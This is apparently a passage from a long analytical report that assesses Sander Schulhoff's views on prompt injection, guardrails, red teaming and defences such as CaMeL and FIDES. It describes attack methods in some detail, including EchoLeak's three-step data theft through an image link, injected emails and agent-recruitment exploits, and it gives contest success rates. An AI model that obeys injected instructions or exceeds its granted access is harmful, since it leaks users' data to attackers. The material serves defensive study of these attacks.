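His evidence that guardrails don't deter attackers is weaker. He writes that people in his live contests "were not dissuaded" by guardrails, even if they needed a bit longer. But these people had come to break defenses, often for prize money. An attacker who tries the same trick on many companies' assistants may well move on to an easier target.

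Schulhoff also criticizes how vendors sell guardrails. In his account, which he calls somewhat speculative, a vendor runs an automated attack tool on a company's model, shows the alarmed security chief the hate speech the model produced, and offers a guardrail as the remedy. The same tool would succeed against any model, so the demonstration doesn't show that the customer's is unusually vulnerable. He writes that people in the industry complained to him about misleading evaluations and about products tested mainly in English, though translating an attack is a well-known way to get past guardrails. On the podcast he went further and spoke of fabricated statistics. He names no company, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

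The essay says guardrails "don't protect you," but a paper Schulhoff co-authored is milder. Nasr and colleagues write that detectors can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defense. Schulhoff's best reply is that guardrails make their buyers overconfident. A company that connects an agent to its mailbox because it trusts the filter may end up worse off than a company with no filter. He allows that narrow guardrails may be useful, for instance to keep a chatbot from discussing competitors.

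Anthropic's results suggest that added safeguards can help a lot, though not everywhere. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic built these safeguards for its own models, so the figures are not evidence that filters sold separately by other companies work.

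Not all software companies defend guardrails as a solution either. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares them to web application firewalls, which screen traffic to websites, and calls them at best a safety net for known attacks. It adds that a guardrail as powerful as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. David C advises buyers to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how they reduce it. This advice is better than Schulhoff's blanket rejection of guardrails, provided buyers also ask for results against adaptive attacks.

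### 5. There has been no meaningful progress, and greater capability will not bring it

Schulhoff said in December 2025 that there had been "no meaningful progress" on prompt injection or jailbreaking since their discovery. He had heard experts predict that models would become more robust as they became more capable, but he saw this improvement only in static benchmarks and said people could still trick any model in under an hour.

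A contest that Gray Swan ran with AI laboratories and government institutes is the best public test of both claims. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each participant controlled one passage in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. An attack succeeded if it caused a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant checking for urgent mail mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

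Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted but beat Opus in only 13, even though they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This differs markedly from the 2025 contest, in which people beat every challenge, though the newer contest was harder in one respect because it required concealment.

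Attackers also gained little by practicing on weaker models. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81% of the time.

The contest partly supports Schulhoff on capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with so few models a correlation of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, although the two had similar GPQA scores. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the larger models were harder to attack. The team concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

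Schulhoff made an exception for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that the company trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. He said that they make it much harder to get information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons out of Claude, though people still manage it in under an hour. This is a larger concession than he seems to realize, because the classifiers screen inputs and outputs, which makes them guardrails by his own definition. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher has since claimed to have bypassed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only general public information.

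Schulhoff explained well why agents are harder to protect. A developer can train a model never to discuss bomb-making, but an email assistant has to send some emails and refuse to send others. But in 2026, the results for agents improved too. Claude Opus 5, from July, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

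Zero successes in 129 scenarios don't show that the problem is solved, because they are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind, and real attackers will look for different ones. Opus 5 is also no longer the newest model, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Still, the improvements are large enough that "no meaningful progress" is no longer a fair description. VentureBeat's figures for browser agents without safeguards fall from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for the more powerful Mythos Preview. This doesn't establish that greater capability caused the improvement, because a developer that trains each new model against injection will see capability and resistance to injection improve together even if capability contributes nothing.

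### His forecasts for 2026

On the podcast, Schulhoff predicted a market correction within a year, perhaps within six months, in which revenue "completely dries up" for companies selling guardrails and automated red teaming. A year later there is no public sign of a collapse. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI made a deal in March 2026 involving Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, and the security vendor NeuralTrust says it has raised $20 million. But Schulhoff had already said that buyers and investors were paying for companies with little revenue, so new deals don't show he was wrong. Sales figures could show whether he was right, but these companies rarely publish them.

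He also predicted no significant progress in solving adversarial robustness within the year. He was right if progress means a guarantee inside the model, but wrong about at least one leading developer if it means that attacks fail far more often than before. His own measure was how long a person needs to trick a model, which Anthropic's percentages don't show directly. But the 24 scenarios in which nobody beat Opus 4.5 suggest that an hour was often not enough even before 2026.

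## What he recommends for red teaming and for deploying agents

### Red teaming

Schulhoff's advice on red teaming follows from his view that attackers can break every current model. On Lenny's Podcast he pointed out that most companies rent a model from an AI lab. He counts more than 2,000 automated attack tools, and said their developers usually test them on those same models. A company therefore learns nothing new about the model it rents by using such a tool.

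Schulhoff wants companies to attack the systems they deploy at the points where the model connects to other software and data. He expects ordinary faults there that a company can fix itself, such as a database that gives the model data the user shouldn't see, or code that runs without isolation. He thinks only the labs should test the bare model, and he wants their safety reports to use adaptive attacks instead of static evaluations. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with starting to include human attackers.

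His case against automated tools is weaker when a company is still choosing a model. Every model in the 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection could be beaten, but some were far harder to beat than others. An automated tool can also attack a whole system, for instance by checking whether a planted email makes an assistant send out customer records. He allows in the essay that the tools may have value if "used in specific ways" but doesn't say which ways.

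Schulhoff also discourages new attack research. On the podcast he endorsed a blog post called *Do not write that jailbreak paper* and said that everyone already knows the models can be broken, so new attacks mostly help attackers. He conceded that demonstrations remind people not to deploy unsafe systems. He prefers research on defense, though he knows of no promising direction.

This advice is sound for routine jailbreaks but too broad for the whole field. It is also hard to reconcile with his own work. HackAPrompt pays people to find attacks and publishes many of them, and *The Attacker Moves Second* had come out only two months before the podcast. But users of a new defense can learn things from tests of it that they would not learn from seeing one more chatbot broken. Researchers are also still learning a good deal from attacks on system designs, as the work on groups of agents described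 below shows.

### What he sells

Schulhoff sells the kind of expertise he tells companies to acquire. In his essay, he first recommends hiring an expert or retraining the security team, and he points readers to a live course on AI red teaming. The essay ends by advertising that course, which has taught more than 1,000 professionals, along with a self-paced version and a certification exam called AIRTP+ (AI Red Teaming Professional). HackAPrompt also sells private red-teaming engagements, workshops and security advice. On the podcast he joked that he wants to "scare people into not buying stuff," but a company that took his advice could easily move its budget from filters to training and consulting.

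His conflict of interest affects some of his advice more than the rest. He gains nothing by telling the owner of a simple chatbot to buy no defense, and Microsoft, which has no stake in his courses, recommends similar limits on agents. His claim that companies need an AI security expert on staff benefits him most, and he supports it only with anecdotes. He is also inconsistent about who that expert should be. His essay says "probably not a classical security person," but on the podcast he said that only cybersecurity professionals can handle the problem in the short term, and later that companies need both kinds of expert.

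### Chatbots, code and retrieval

His rule for deployment is that a user can make an AI leak any data it can reach and take any action available to it, in any order. Developers should therefore give the system only the access its job requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has a broader version of the rule, in which anything an agent can do for its user could also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's prompt injection. This version is better because the attacker is often someone other than the user.

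Schulhoff's rule is too strong as a description of current models, but it is still the right assumption for a designer. Willison reported in June 2026 on a challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. He still would not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

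For a plain chatbot that takes no actions and sees only its own user's data, Schulhoff recommends no defense. A user may trick it into saying something offensive, but could get the same text from ChatGPT or fake a screenshot by editing the web page. He warns developers to make sure that the chatbot meets both conditions.

Systems that run code need isolation. MathGPT ran code written by the model on the same server that held its secret key. Schulhoff recommends running the code in a container on a separate system and returning only sanitized output. He considers prompt injection "completely solved" for that site once this is done. He is right if the container holds no secrets and has no outside connection that an attacker could use. The second condition is easy to get wrong. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved internet domains, but one of these was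 Anthropic's own file service. Willison described in January 2026 how the security firm PromptArmor used that service to send a user's files to an attacker's account.

The essay also sees no problem with retrieval systems, chatbots that look up documents before answering, as long as the data permissions are right. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a clear counterexample. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal company data by sending one email:

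1. An employee asks Copilot a question, and the system retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents.
2. Instructions hidden in the email lead Copilot to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
3. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

The attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier, its link filter and its restrictions on outside websites. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so correct permissions would not have prevented the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

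Willison calls the three conditions that together allow this theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. Schulhoff made a similar point on the podcast, saying that trouble starts when a system takes in data that anyone on the internet could have written. His essay applies the same condition to retrieval systems.

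Browser agents usually combine all three. Schulhoff's example is Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, which leaked a user's account data after reading a malicious web page. He says that more than once, researchers reported the flaw and Perplexity announced a patch, but the flaw was still there. He concludes that Perplexity couldn't fix it without removing many of the browser's features.

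### CaMeL and the email agent

Schulhoff's main example of a dangerous deployment is an email agent. A user asks it to read recent emails and forward the operational ones, such as a notice about a fire alarm inspection, to the head of operations. One email contains an instruction to also forward the messages to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it leaks company data, and the user may not notice because the head of operations still gets the emails.

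He discusses CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, as a partial defense. On the podcast, he said that CaMeL looks at the user's request and grants only the permissions it needs. If the user asks for a summary, the agent can read emails but not send them, so an injected instruction to send one fails. If the user asks it to forward an email, the agent needs both permissions, and he concluded that CaMeL can't help. In February 2026 he added a note to his essay calling this account "a mischaracterization of the original implementation of CaMeL" and saying that the attack doesn't work against CaMeL. He left the mistaken passage in place below the note.

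Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the actual design:

- A **privileged model** sees only the user's request. It writes a program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that sets out the steps.
- A **quarantined model** reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an address. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answers.
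- An **interpreter** runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. It checks this information against security policies before each tool call.

The first two parts come from a design Willison proposed in 2023. DeepMind found a flaw in it. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document using the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, so it can ask the user before sending anything there.

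For Schulhoff's forwarding request, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```
for email in get_recent_emails():
    if ask_quarantined_model("Is this operational?", email):
        forward_email(email, recipient=head_of_operations)
```

The privileged model writes this program before the system opens any email, and the recipient comes from the user's request. A hostile email can include an instruction to copy in a stranger, but the quarantined model that reads it can only answer yes or no, and the program sends only to the user's recipient. The agent can therefore read and send email without letting an attacker add a recipient.

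The attacker can still influence the yes-or-no answer. They could get a hostile email forwarded, such as a fake invoice that looks more credible because a colleague passed it on. If the program instead showed the quarantined model all the emails at once and asked for a list, one hostile email could cause the model to add private messages to the list or leave out the fire alarm notice.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this kind of manipulation branch steering. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, using an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice to lead the agents to an attacker's website.

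Policies can limit the damage, but a strict one would interrupt the user before almost every forward, because the head of operations was probably not an original recipient of most of the emails. A looser policy would let a wrongly selected private message through.

### Costs, limits and successors

CaMeL makes agents less useful, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that agents using CaMeL complete 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, but gives no figure for the same model without it. As a rough comparison, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complete 75% and 78% of AgentDojo tasks with no defense. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran that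 test with an adapted version of CaMeL, so it may understate what CaMeL can do.

Peters-Gill and colleagues directly compared results with and without CaMeL on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

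Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL commits to a plan before it sees any data. It can't plan for a request like "do what this email asks," because the steps are in the untrusted text. A company also has to write and maintain policies for its tools. Tallam and Miller add that information can leak through a program's behavior. If a program reads a secret number and visits a website that many times, anyone who counts the visits learns the number.

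Later designs address some of these limits. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a screen and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a plan before it runs. If the plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, the system rejects it and asks the model to repair it.

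Groups of agents create another gap. Schulhoff's host read out part of a researcher's report about ServiceNow, whose software automates office work. The researcher had made a harmless-looking agent recruit more powerful ones, which could then change database records and send email outside the company, even though the product's prompt injection protection was on. Schulhoff said this might be the first case with "actual damage," but the passage read out describes a researcher's test.

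Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL defense doesn't fully prevent prompt injection. In their test, one agent read job applications from a database, a second summarized them, and a third emailed the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The team's fix passes untrusted data between agents separately from instructions. Across five models, the average attack success rate on their benchmark was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL defenses and zero with the fix. However, the attacks were not adaptive, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense. The fix's design is stronger evidence than these results, because it keeps untrusted text out of the instructions that determine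 an agent's plan.

Related ideas have begun to reach products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before an agent uses a sensitive tool. An agent that has read a private file can't post a public comment without approval. FIDES is still experimental, and if a developer forgets to label a tool, it treats that tool's data as trusted and public. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026, is simpler. It restricts outgoing network requests, so an injection may still distort an answer but has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk.

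### Asking a person to approve each action

Schulhoff said on the podcast that asking a person to approve risky actions is very good for security, but he doubted the practice would last because people want AIs that "just go and do stuff." He was proved right in August 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier, instead of the user, would review its programming agent's actions by default on most plans.

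The same announcement suggests that he overestimated how well human approval works. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to the figures Willison quotes, only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result fits the familiar problem that people stop reading requests they see all the time.

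Auto mode's classifier resembles the guardrails Schulhoff dismisses, but in this test it did far better than people. It still missed 11% of the commands, and Rehberger's malicious archive got past it later that month. Systems like CaMeL and FIDES offer a compromise because they can allow routine actions by rule and ask a person only when an action would break a policy.

### Harm in 2026

In December 2025 Schulhoff predicted that real-world harm from tricked agents would begin within a year. He expected losses of money and data, and eventually physical injuries. The table lists cases by the month they were reported. All are from Willison's running record except one, which is from *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Schneier, 2026).

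| Case | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email assistant (January) | An injected email made it send the contents of dozens of private emails to an outside form | Demonstration, since fixed |
| Cline, a programming agent (March) | An attacker published an unauthorized release | Actual damage |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May) | Messages from the agent could leak links to private files | Demonstration |
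| Instagram (June) | Hackers got Meta's support chatbot to give them access to other people's accounts | Actual damage |
| Copilot for Word (July) | Hidden instructions copied themselves from one document to the next | Demonstration, no complete fix at the time |
| Court filing (August) | Someone hid instructions to AI in a legal document | Real attempt, no known damage |

The Cline case began with prompt injection. The project used Claude to sort incoming bug reports, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could make Claude run commands. The sorting job had no access to the passwords for publishing releases, as least privilege requires. But it shared stored files with the job that did, and an attacker could use those files to steal the passwords. Cline was slow to act on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published a release that installed another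 AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The attacker did nothing worse, but could have used the same access to spread malicious code. Testing the connections between the two jobs, the kind of red teaming Schulhoff recommends, might have found the flaw.

The Instagram hackers simply asked the chatbot to link an account to a new email address. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, because the chatbot did what Meta had built it to do. The attack still illustrates Schulhoff's rule, because Meta gave a chatbot the power to hand over accounts and users got it to do so.

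Schulhoff's forecast was therefore right, but none of the documented cases involved physical injury or a large known financial loss. Willison had predicted a disaster for programming agents in 2026 on the scale of the *Challenger* accident, and in August he still hoped to be proved wrong. Public reports probably miss some thefts, because a victim of an attack like EchoLeak would have seen only a broken image.
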